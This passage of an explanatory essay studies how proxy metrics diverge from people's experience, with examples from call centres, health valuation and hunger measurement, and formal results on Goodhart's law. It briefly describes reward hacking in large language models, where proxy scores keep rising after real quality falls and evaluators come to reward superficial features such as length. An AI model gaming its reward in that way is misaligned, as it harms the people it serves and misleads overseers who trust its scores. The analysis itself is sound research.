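# Measuring the gap between what an objective function measures and what people experience, with examples from health, law and agriculture

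## What is an objective function, and how can its score differ from what people experience?

An objective function is the quantity that people set a system to maximise or minimise. In machine learning the term has a precise meaning. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe it as a mathematical expression that takes large values when a model performs badly and small values when it performs well. Training means changing the model's internal numbers, its parameters, a little at a time so that the value falls. (Some systems use a reward, which training pushes up. The difference is one of sign.) For a model that predicts something from past records, a common form is

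$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the information on file about case $i$, $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction, $y_i$ is the outcome on record, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows with the distance between the last two. Practitioners call $y_i$ the label. A good deal hangs on it. If a hospital wants to know who will fall ill, and the label is the size of last year's bill, then a perfect score means a perfect forecast of bills.

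Organisations have objective functions too, though they seldom write them as formulas. A call centre that pays bonuses for short calls has one, and its staff search for ways to score well on it, as an algorithm does when it trains a model. Rudner and Toner use compulsory training to illustrate what they call the ideal, design and revealed specifications. A firm's leaders want employees to understand a subject (the ideal), require them to attend a session once a year (the design), and probably get employees who sit through the session but mostly ignore it (the revealed).

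In that example, attendance is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the target outcome, which is what they want the objective to serve. Proxies are nearly universal because target outcomes are often hard to measure or agree on. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as whether a person has committed a crime, from targets that somebody could measure but in practice doesn't, such as a patient's detailed health needs. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) adds that some outcomes arrive too late to guide decisions, such as the informed citizens and satisfied lives that education is supposed to produce decades later. Manheim also notes that the people setting a goal may disagree about what it is, in which case no single number can reflect everything they want. A proxy can still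 be good enough. Rudner and Toner note that machine learning has advanced fastest on tasks where decent proxies are easy to find. For example, "misclassify as few of these training images as possible" works well as a substitute for "classify any image correctly".

### From a phone call to a number

Three steps usually lie between what a person experiences and the number a system optimises. First, somebody decides which part of the experience matters and names a target outcome. Then somebody picks a proxy for that outcome, and a machine or a clerk records the proxy as data. For example, a help line might score its agents on average call length, with shorter calls earning better scores.

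A caller wants to get through, reach someone who understands the question, get an answer and perhaps stop worrying. Managers reduce this to a target outcome, "the caller's problem is solved", which counts a call as a success even if the caller got the answer only after three humiliating transfers. A caller may also hang up delighted with advice that is wrong. An experience measure, which comes from the affected people themselves, would count that call as a success. The target outcome would count it as a failure, and would be the better guide in this case.

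The next step is to measure whether calls are short instead of whether they solved the problem. A short call can be a sign of good work, because an agent who knows the answer gives it faster, but a call also ends quickly when the agent gives up on it. Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well a measurement captures the concept people say it measures. Call length has some validity as a measure of efficiency but little as a measure of help. Call length also depends on what people call about. In *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005) analysed a full year of calls, from 1999, to an Israeli bank's small call centre. Calls for help with the bank's website took longest on average, and calls from potential new customers were the shortest. From August, a separate pool of agents took the website calls. A ranking by call length would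 have placed that pool last, however well its agents did their work.

The last step is recording, which people outside the organisation rarely see. About a fifth of the bank's callers who asked for an agent gave up while still in the queue. They have no call length, so an average of call lengths leaves them out. Among the calls that agents answered, 7% lasted less than ten seconds in the first ten months of the year, against 2% in November and December. The centre's manager discovered that the main cause was agents hanging up on customers to get extra rest, until the centre took steps against it in October. The log recorded each of these hang-ups as a short answered call, which would improve a score that rewards short calls. The centre answered very roughly 24,000 to 32,000 calls a month, so the extra five percentage points come to more than a thousand callers a month. Brown and colleagues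 remark that such hang-ups are not uncommon and often come from incentive schemes that put too much weight on short talk time, although the motive they report at this bank was rest.

The rule for recording a score can change it a lot without anyone misbehaving. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, publishes an "average speed of answer" for its national phone line. McIntyre (2026), in *Social Security Wait Time Jumps To An Hour*, gives the figure for 2025 as 15.9 minutes, down from 27.9 the year before. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that the agency counts a caller who immediately asks for a callback as having waited zero minutes. People who stayed on hold until they reached an employee waited 59 minutes on average, Nextgov/FCW reported, and the agency's calculation excludes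 people who hung up or got a busy signal. If the zeros account for the whole difference between 15.9 and 59 minutes, about 27 of every 100 callers in the agency's average stayed on hold until they reached an employee (15.9 divided by 59).

According to the Social Security Administration (2025), the agency's inspector general found the published numbers accurate, so McIntyre goes too far in concluding that they "aren't entirely true". The inspector general also found that the average wait fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September, while the line served 65% more callers than in the previous year. The published figure was a correct average of time on hold. As Fox News explained, it left out the wait for a callback, so it did not measure the time until help arrived. An hour's wait for a callback is easier than an hour on hold because the caller can do other things, but it should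 probably not count as zero. The agency also stopped publishing callback waits in the summer of 2025, so an outsider cannot work out how much of the improvement came from faster help and how much from a shift towards callbacks.

### Three forms of the gap

A *ranking error* occurs when the proxy puts people or cases in a different order from the target outcome. Suppose one agent averages four minutes a call and solves 60 of every 100 problems, while a colleague averages seven minutes and solves 85. Ranking them by shortest call puts the agent who solves fewer problems first. Such errors matter whenever a system uses the ranking to choose. An investigator can detect them by comparing the proxy and the target outcome for the same cases, for example by calling back a random sample of each agent's callers. The comparison has to cover the end of the scale where the decisions fall, because a strong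 overall correlation can hide ranking errors there. Manheim points out that height and basketball skill go together, yet among the very tallest people the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few.

*Divergence over time* means that the proxy improves while the target outcome or the experience measure stalls or gets worse. For example, average call length drops from six minutes to four while more people call again about the same problem. Detecting this requires repeated measurements of both quantities under the same recording rules, preferably starting before the bonus began. Divergence can also happen when models are trained. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in the training of a large AI model. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build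 the evaluator, and the score for these outputs comes to depend on superficial signs of quality.

A *group difference* exists when the same proxy score means different things for different groups of people. A five-minute call may mean a solved problem for a fluent speaker and a surrender for someone struggling with the language. In symbols, with $P$ for the proxy, $T$ for the target outcome and $G$ for the group, there is some score $p$ at which

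$$E[T \mid P=p,\, G=a] \neq E[T \mid P=p,\, G=b].$$

Detecting a group difference in how a proxy relates to its target outcome requires both measures for the same people, a record of each person's group, and enough people from each group at similar scores. Investigators can easily miss the difference if they check only the proxy, because a model may predict its label equally well for both groups even when the label is inaccurate for one of them. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that comparing a model's performance across groups, the usual test for fairness, does not directly address whether the model predicts the intended concept at all. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) explains that when the error between the proxy label and the true label is not random, good performance on the proxy does not guarantee accuracy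 on the true label. Medical costs are the standard example. Black patients typically had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they faced barriers to getting care. Ranking both groups together by cost therefore places some sicker people below healthier ones.

Past decisions can also distort the data used for all three forms. Suppose the help line trains a model to predict which callers will ring back with an unsolved problem, so that it can send them to a specialist. In the old records, the hardest cases had already gone to specialists, who solved many of them, so hard cases look easy. This is called *decision dependency*. The earlier decisions changed the recorded outcomes, so the records don't show what would have happened otherwise, and adding more records of the same kind won't fix this. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making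 Algorithms* (2022) describes a method that works when investigators have measured every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome, but a call log is unlikely to include them all. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) addresses decision dependency together with measurement error, because the two interact in deployed systems.

### Wrong from the start, or spoiled by use

Some proxies are wrong before anyone optimises them. One example is the comparison between the bank's two pools of agents, since website questions take longer. Rudner and Toner describe another, a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants' résumés and trained on the résumés of people it had hired before. The label amounted to "resembles our past hires", and the tool marked down résumés containing words like "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", even though no applicant had gamed it.

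Other proxies are sound until someone uses them as targets. Manheim imagines a teacher who correctly notices that students who ask questions learn more, and then makes the number of questions part of the grade. Students start asking questions to raise the count, and some of those questions get in the way of learning. Gresham College's *The Perverse and the Reverse*, a lecture on badly set targets, gives a real example. A financial firm tied its help-line bonuses to the minutes spent on each query, and the agents quickly found they could hit the target fairly accurately.

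We can distinguish these faults using data from before the reward began. If the proxy already failed to track the target outcome, it was a bad choice, and gentler incentives or more honest staff will not fix it. If it tracked the outcome then but no longer does, under the same recording rules, we should suspect *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a system searches for higher values of its proxy or how strongly it is rewarded for them. A proxy can have both faults, and call length probably does.

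Passing tests before launch therefore shows only that a proxy worked under the conditions at that time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation between proxy and target in reference data does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected target. This does not mean that every proxy becomes harmful, or that more optimisation always makes things worse. In the statistical settings that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) works through, optimising a proxy hard can remain useful, become useless or do damage, depending on how often the target and the error take extreme values.

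### Goodhart, Kerr, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. He was making a narrow point about monetary policy. Central banks had each targeted the measure of the money supply with the steadiest relation to incomes and inflation, and the relation then broke down, most severely for the measures they had picked. In a later note, *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Steven Kerr's 1975 article on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B was about organisations that reward one kind of behaviour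 and are disappointed not to get another, which can happen without any statistical relation collapsing. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward scheme that looks foolish may be a sensible way to do so.

The social scientist Donald Campbell made the broadest claim, and Manheim thinks Campbell had the idea first. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979), Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, which is close to the help line, an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled and got quick, ineffective interviews. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern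 wrote the sentence that most people now quote under Goodhart's name, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. In the passage, which Wikiwand's *Goodhart's law* reproduces, Strathern observes that the more a 2.1 (an upper second-class degree) becomes what everyone expects, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Strathern's formulation is the most absolute of the four, and taken literally it is too strong. Goodhart said only "tend to". Campbell, who admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, named two US indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion, the census and the cost-of-living index, and wanted researchers to find out why.

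## Can experience be measured well enough to compare it with a score?

Comparing a proxy with people's experience requires measuring that experience, and this second measurement can also be wrong. If callers to a help line report less satisfaction while average call length improves, the service may have got worse, callers may have come to expect more, or satisfied callers may have stopped answering surveys. Researchers in health and nutrition have worked for decades on telling such explanations apart. Their methods are fairly reliable for groups who answer the same questions over time, but much less reliable for individuals or for comparisons between countries.

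### Questionnaires and diaries

A patient-reported outcome is a patient's own account of symptoms or daily life, which no clinician has interpreted. Hospitals and drug trials usually collect it with a fixed questionnaire. A common one, the EQ-5D-5L, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Patients rate each area on five levels, from "no problems" to "extreme problems", according to *Better data for better decisions* by NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. Five areas with five levels give 3,125 possible health states.

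A clinic can compare a patient's answers before and after treatment directly, but to compare a hip operation with an antidepressant, somebody has to decide how much pain counts against how much anxiety. A value set does this by giving each health state a number, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) derives the new UK values from 1,200 interviews with members of the public, using a method called the time trade-off. The interviewer finds how many years in full health a person considers as good as, say, ten years in a poor state. If the answer is seven, the state is worth 0.7. Multiplying that value by the years a patient spends in the state gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which NICE uses to judge treatments. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new set, according to *NICE has updated how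 it values quality of life*, from the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade body.

Other measures cover life as a whole instead of health. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* quotes the usual question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", and reports that passing moods hardly affect the answers. The question is therefore poorly suited to judging a single service, because one bad phone call will hardly affect the answers either.

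Finer measures track people's feelings over the course of a day. In experience sampling, researchers contact people at random times and ask how they feel. In the day reconstruction method, which is less intrusive, people divide the previous day into episodes and report what they did, who was there and how they felt. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped develop this method, describes a summary called the U-index in *QALYs versus Experience* (2008). It is the share of a person's time spent in episodes whose strongest negative feeling outweighed the strongest positive one. American women averaged about 18%. The tenth of people who suffered most accounted for nearly 40% of the total, which an average would hide. Because the index compares each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings, someone who gives high numbers to every feeling scores the same as someone who gives low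 ones.

Happiness measured from moment to moment correlates only about 0.4 with life satisfaction, or perhaps 0.6 after a correction for noise. Anyone checking a proxy against experience therefore has to say which kind of experience they mean.

### Eight questions about food

The Food Insecurity Experience Scale comes from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Interviewers ask whether, in the past 12 months, a lack of money or other resources ever caused a person to:

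- worry about not having enough food
- be unable to eat healthy and nutritious food
- eat only a few kinds of food
- skip a meal
- eat less than they thought they should
- live in a household that ran out of food
- go hungry without eating
- go a whole day without eating

The score is the number of yeses. That looks crude, since a day without food is much worse than a worry, but a statistical model gives the conditions under which the count is enough. Cafiero, Nord and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for estimating comparable prevalence rates of food insecurity experienced by adults*, use the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It puts people and questions on one scale of severity. If $\theta_h$ is the severity of person $h$'s food insecurity and $\beta_i$ the severity of the experience in question $i$, then

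$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{\theta_h-\beta_i}}{1+e^{\theta_h-\beta_i}}.$$

A person whose severity equals the question's has a 50% chance of saying yes. The chance is 73% for a person one unit above the question's severity and 12% for a person two units below it. Analysts estimate each $\beta_i$ from how many people say yes to question $i$, assuming that fewer people report worse experiences.

We can see why the count is enough by comparing two people who each said yes to just one of the same two questions, one to question 1 and the other to question 2. For a person of any given severity, the first pattern is $e^{\beta_2-\beta_1}$ times as likely as the second. This ratio doesn't depend on the person's own severity $\theta_h$, so knowing which question got the yes adds nothing to our knowledge of how badly off the person is. Someone who reports only a severe experience has also denied the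 milder ones, and those denials are evidence of lower severity.

All this holds only if the answers fit the model, and Cafiero and colleagues test that in each country. They flag questions that people answer more erratically than the model predicts, which is often a sign of a bad translation. Even when the fit is good, eight answers leave too much uncertainty about any one person to decide who should receive aid. Estimating the share of a population above some level of severity is easier, because individual errors partly cancel.

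Comparing countries is the hardest part. Skipping a meal may be a relatively worse sign in one country than in another, so the analysts align each country's questions with a global standard and set aside those that don't fit. This corrects for a question that is out of line with the other seven, but not for people being more reluctant to say yes to all eight. Because the method assumes that the remaining questions are, on average, equally severe everywhere, it can't distinguish a general reluctance to admit hunger from less hunger.

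In *Measuring the state of global food insecurity* (2026), Derek Headey of the International Food Policy Research Institute points out that the scale puts severe food insecurity in Niger at 7.7% in 2021, although 50.6% of the population lived in extreme poverty. Jamaica, Peru and the Dominican Republic have poverty rates under 5% but food insecurity above 20%. Headey calls these figures implausible, which seems right. Frongillo (2022) reviewed the evidence for such scales and found them reliable and accurate against more definitive measures, but accepted that answers to some questions depend on context. The scale could work well within most countries and still rank countries badly.

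### Counting calories instead

FAO's older measure, the prevalence of undernourishment, involves no questions about hunger. FAO's *Prevalence of undernourishment* (2019) defines it as

$$\text{PoU} = \int_{x<\text{MDER}} f(x)\,dx,$$

where $f(x)$ is the estimated distribution of daily calories across the population and MDER is the minimum energy requirement, averaged over age and sex. The mean of the distribution often comes from national accounts of food produced, traded and stored. Its spread comes from household surveys or, where there are none, from figures such as income inequality. The result is a percentage of the population, and it cannot identify a single undernourished person. FAO puts the likely margin of error above 2.5 percentage points in most countries.

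The two measures give very different totals. For 2025, UN Statistics Division's *Zero hunger* reports 645 million people who were undernourished (7.8% of the world) and 2.1 billion who were moderately or severely food insecure (25.8%). Undernourishment was slightly below its 2015 rate of 8.0%, while 527 million more people than in 2015 were food insecure. The figures are compatible because a family that fills up on cheap starch and worries about next week is food insecure but may get enough calories not to count as undernourished. Academics Stand Against Poverty objects that the calorie measure also misses people who have enough energy for a sedentary life but not for their physical work, and people who lack iron or vitamins. The experience scale doesn't measure how much people ate or whether they are malnourished, as FAO's *Measuring hunger, food security and food consumption* explains.

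By FAO's count, five of the eight questions on its scale are about events, such as a day without food, and three are about perceptions, such as worry. People can misreport an event, but whether it happened is a matter of fact. Critics still dismiss such scales as subjective. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2025) used that word when it ended its annual household food security reports, which drew on the survey that was a model for FAO's scale.

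### Wanting and feeling

The time trade-off records what people want, which Kahneman calls decision utility. Economists infer it from choices, including imaginary ones. Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels while people live through it, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. A healthy person asked to value blindness isn't experiencing it, and Kahneman argues that their answer measures fear.

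People's judgment of a condition can differ greatly from their everyday mood while living with it. In a study that Kahneman describes, researchers compared healthy people, patients with a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag) and former patients whose colostomy had been reversed. The three groups reported much the same everyday mood. Yet former patients remembered the period as terrible, and in a time trade-off they would give up twice as much of their remaining life as current patients would to avoid the condition. Kahneman's explanation is that a question about a colostomy makes people imagine somebody who is thinking about it, whereas patients mostly think about other things. Chronic pain and depression are exceptions, because sufferers cannot turn their attention away from them.

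A health service has to decide whose values to use, because the choice affects how worthwhile a treatment looks. Suppose the public values life with a condition at 0.6 and patients value it at 0.8, where 1 is full health. A cure that lasts ten years gains 4 QALYs by the public's values and only 2 by the patients'. Ten extra years of life with the condition gain 6 QALYs by the public's values and 8 by the patients'. Using patients' values therefore makes it look more worthwhile to keep disabled people alive and less worthwhile to cure them.

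Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations Of Utility And Their Implications For The Valuation Of Health*, argue that decision utility is unlikely to yield meaningful data about experiences, and that economists should measure experience more directly. Dolan (2008), in *Developing methods that really do value the ‘Q’ in the QALY*, adds that doing so might give mental health services higher priority. The usual argument for using the public's values instead is that the public pays. A more awkward objection to relying on experience is that, as *Thinking about it* notes, patients are often willing to give up many years of life to be rid of conditions to which they seem to have adapted. This would be a mistake if their good mood were all that mattered, but it is far from obvious that they are mistaken.

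Asking patients to do the time trade-off does not solve the problem. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* that someone with a long-standing lung disease must then imagine full health. *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* argues that neither the patients' perspective nor the public's should stand alone, and that the public must at least understand what patients report before it judges. That seems about right for dividing a budget among strangers, but the natural place to start in finding out whether a system serves the people it affects is their own reports.

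### Where reports go wrong

Memory distorts people's ratings of their experiences in a predictable way. Kahneman and colleagues had colonoscopy patients rate their pain every minute. One patient's examination lasted 8 minutes and another's lasted 22, and the second patient clearly had more pain. Afterwards the first patient gave the worse rating, because that examination ended at a painful moment. The average of the pain at the worst moment and at the end predicts such ratings well, and duration hardly matters. In a related experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by one degree. Up to 80% chose to repeat the longer trial. A survey sent after a service has ended will measure these memories rather than the total discomfort. The memories matter in their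 own right because they influence whether people come back.

Adaptation and response shift are easy to confuse. A person who adapts really feels better, perhaps after learning to use a walking stick or taking up a gentler sport. In a response shift, the person's standard changes, as when an 80-year-old reports good health but means good for an 80-year-old. People may also interpret the words of a question differently. Brazier and colleagues mention a patient with a spinal cord injury who took "walking" to include using a wheelchair.

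Surveys also underrepresent the people who are worst off. In a Swedish survey of 46,169 people, only 0.1%, a few dozen, reported the most severe level of mobility problems. People in very poor health may be unable or unwilling to answer, and those who do are probably coping better than those who don't.

Finally, people may distort their answers when something depends on what they say. Families who expect food aid have a reason to report more hunger than they experience. FAO recommends telling respondents that their answers will not affect any benefits, and keeping interviewers separate from aid programmes. Both precautions fail once an agency uses the answers to allocate aid, because the experience measure has then become a target.

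### Correcting for different uses of a scale

Anchoring vignettes help adjust for differences in how people use the same rating scale. For example, Ana and Ben might both rate their own pain at 3, where 1 means none and 5 means extreme, but mean different amounts of pain. In the method, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues set out in 2004, respondents rate themselves and then rate short descriptions of invented people on the same scale.

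| Person rated | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A man whose headache goes after one tablet | 1 | 2 |
| A woman whose back hurts too much to sit through a working day | 2 | 4 |
| A man who needs help dressing because of constant pain | 4 | 5 |
| Themselves | 3 | 3 |

Ana's pain falls between the bad back and the constant pain, and Ben's between the headache and the bad back. Ana is in more pain, although both answered 3. Three vignettes create a scale with seven positions (level with a vignette, between two neighbouring ones, or beyond either end), on which Ana gets a 5 and Ben a 3.

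The correction works only if Ana judges the invented people by the standard she applies to herself, and both respondents picture the same amount of pain when they read a description. If Ana rates her own back pain as milder than she would rate the same pain in someone else, the corrected comparison will be misleading.

### Is the person's own report the last word?

One position holds that people's own reports measure experience well enough, because nobody else has access to a person's pain. On this view, an official who overrules such a report replaces a fact with a theory. Dolan similarly argues that it is "much better" to ration care by real experiences than by hypothetical preferences.

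The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum object that people adjust to deprivation. In *Health: perception versus observation* (2002), Sen noted that Kerala, the Indian state with the longest life expectancy, had by far the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with poor schools and clinics, reported very little. People with education and doctors learn which ailments are treatable. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not regard their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to compare and complain. Anyone who took such reports at face value would send help to the wrong state and conclude that the programme had made the women worse off.

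Sen's objection applies more to questions about satisfaction than to questions about events. A woman who thinks hunger is normal can still report that she ate nothing yesterday. Vignettes may also help, because she will probably rate an invented woman in her position as healthy, which at least shows what she counts as healthy. Low expectations make people report fewer problems, so contentment is weak evidence that all is well. A complaint is still strong evidence of harm when the person has little to gain by making it.

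How accurate people's reports of their experience must be depends on which form of the gap an investigator is looking for. Detecting divergence over time requires the least accuracy, because a constant bias cancels out when the same population answers the same questions each year, provided that expectations and response rates hold steady. Comparing groups requires both groups to use the scale in the same way, or vignettes to correct for differences in how they use it. Showing that a score ranks individuals wrongly requires accurate reports from each person, which a short questionnaire answered once seldom provides. No report establishes a cause by itself. Patients who feel worse a year after a clinic changes its booking system might have felt worse anyway, and an investigator can tell whether the change was responsible only by comparing them with similar patients elsewhere.

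## Why does a proxy stop serving people when it is optimised?

When a proxy and people's experience diverge, the right response depends on the cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise, so it affects every inexact measure. Choosing the cases with the highest proxy values selects partly for true quality and partly for lucky measurement errors, so the chosen cases are usually worse than their scores suggest.

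*Extremal* failure occurs when selection reaches values at which the proxy's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings are a poor guide to storm damage.

*Causal* failure occurs when acting on a proxy changes its relationship to the target outcome. A developer who builds many windmills on the windiest site may slow the wind there, so the original measurements no longer apply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models, whose proxy scores can keep rising after their true quality has begun to fall. If informative answers happen to be longer, the automatic evaluator that produces these scores may learn to reward length, and the model then writes longer answers that are no better.

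*Adversarial* failure requires another person with different goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill for the reward, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

### Picking the best of a hundred

Regressional failure is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a health ministry wants to copy the best of 100 clinics but sees only a score $M = G + \xi$ for each, where $G$ is the clinic's true quality and $\xi$ is noise. $G$ and $\xi$ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

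Variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average quality accounts for only half of the winning score, or about 1.8.

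The ministry still chose well, because choosing by the noisy score achieved about 70% of the possible gain. A random pick would gain nothing on average, and a pick with perfect knowledge of quality would gain 2.5. The ministry's only mistake would be to expect the clinic's true quality to match its score of 3.5. Choosing from 10,000 clinics instead of 100 would raise the winning score to about 5.4 and the winner's true quality to about 2.7.

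Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula that also covers noise that depends on quality. If $a$ is the variance of the true value, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance, the real share of a very high score is

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}.$$

With $a=b=1$ and $c=0$ this share is one half, as in the example. The numerator equals the covariance between proxy and target, so the share is positive whenever the two were positively correlated initially. If everything follows a bell curve, selecting harder on such a proxy therefore keeps raising average quality. However, the correlation between score and quality within the selected group shrinks towards zero, so the proxy loses its power to distinguish among the winners. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign because quality still rises.

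### When a few errors are enormous

When errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are almost impossible. Many real quantities have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but do occur, for example when a clerk misplaces a decimal point.

To score at least 10, a clinic of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9, while a clinic of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10. The table shows how many times more likely the better clinic is to reach the required score.

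| Distribution of errors | Required score of 10 | Required score of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 15,000 | about $10^{43}$ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding $x$ proportional to $x^{-2.5}$ | 1.3 | 1.03 |

If errors in the score are normally distributed, the higher a clinic scores, the stronger the evidence that it is good. If the errors are exponential, the evidence eventually stops getting stronger as scores rise. If they follow a power law, very high scores are almost no evidence of quality, because nearly every clinic that scores 100 does so through a rare, very large error, and such errors are almost equally common among good and bad clinics. A ministry that insisted on such scores would be choosing clinics almost at random.

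El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated the effect of selecting more strictly on a proxy when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law. As selection became stricter, the average true value of the selected cases rose at first, then fell sharply to its level without selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general version. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does, the gain in true value vanishes in the limit. If the errors have light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the gain grows without bound.

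The result depends on whether true quality or measurement error has the heavier tail. If a few clinics were far better than the rest, and errors were less extreme, the top scores would mostly reflect real differences in quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that, in this case, the correlation between score and quality among top candidates approaches 1.

A high overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 can backfire when selecting less than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By contrast, selecting the top 1% worked well in the bell-curve example, where the correlation was only 0.71. People deciding how strongly to optimise a proxy should look at its largest errors before its average ones.

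Large errors can also arise when a system changes the people who use it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a service that recommends content to users whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose the algorithm underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores and actual satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The candidate with the highest test score, 61,099, produced actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best available algorithm would have produced 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this toy model as evidence about real services.

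According to a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, hard selection on these models can waste effort but cannot do unlimited damage as long as errors are independent of quality. That limit is not guaranteed when errors depend on quality. Suppose badly run clinics also keep bad records. Their errors vary more, so the most extreme scores come mainly from them, and a ministry that copies only the highest-scoring clinics ends up copying the worst ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example of this kind in which the true value of the selected cases falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

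### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can do harm without any noise, simply by leaving something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of $L$ features, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, all of them things people want more of. True utility $U(s)$ depends on every feature. The system gets a proxy $\tilde U$ that depends on only some of them, and it looks for the state with the highest proxy value subject to

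$$C(s) \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad s_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i.$$

The function $C$ represents limited resources and rises with every feature, so raising any feature uses up some of those resources. The number $b_i$ is the lowest value feature $i$ can take.

Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy. It could then use those resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the system would not yet have reached the highest proxy value.

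Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

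Suppose the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which uses the whole budget and gives a true utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the features it can measure, all four features reach 5 and true utility peaks at 20. An evaluator who looked only at this first half of the process would report a success. The system keeps going because the proxy is at 10 and can still rise. If the lowest possible value is 0, it stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at 0. The proxy has then risen to 14.1, while true utility has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

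Minimising an omitted feature is sometimes right, for example when each unit given up yields a unit of another good worth twice as much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a second theorem about when the harm is certain. Optimising any such proxy will push true utility below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough and that a condition called compactness holds. Compactness here means that, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually runs out of resources or pushes utility below that level.

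### How much harm does the theorem guarantee?

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) objects that the second theorem guarantees too little and that its compactness condition is too restrictive.

Neth's example has two features, such as happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, neither feature can fall below 0, and the feasible states are those with

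$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

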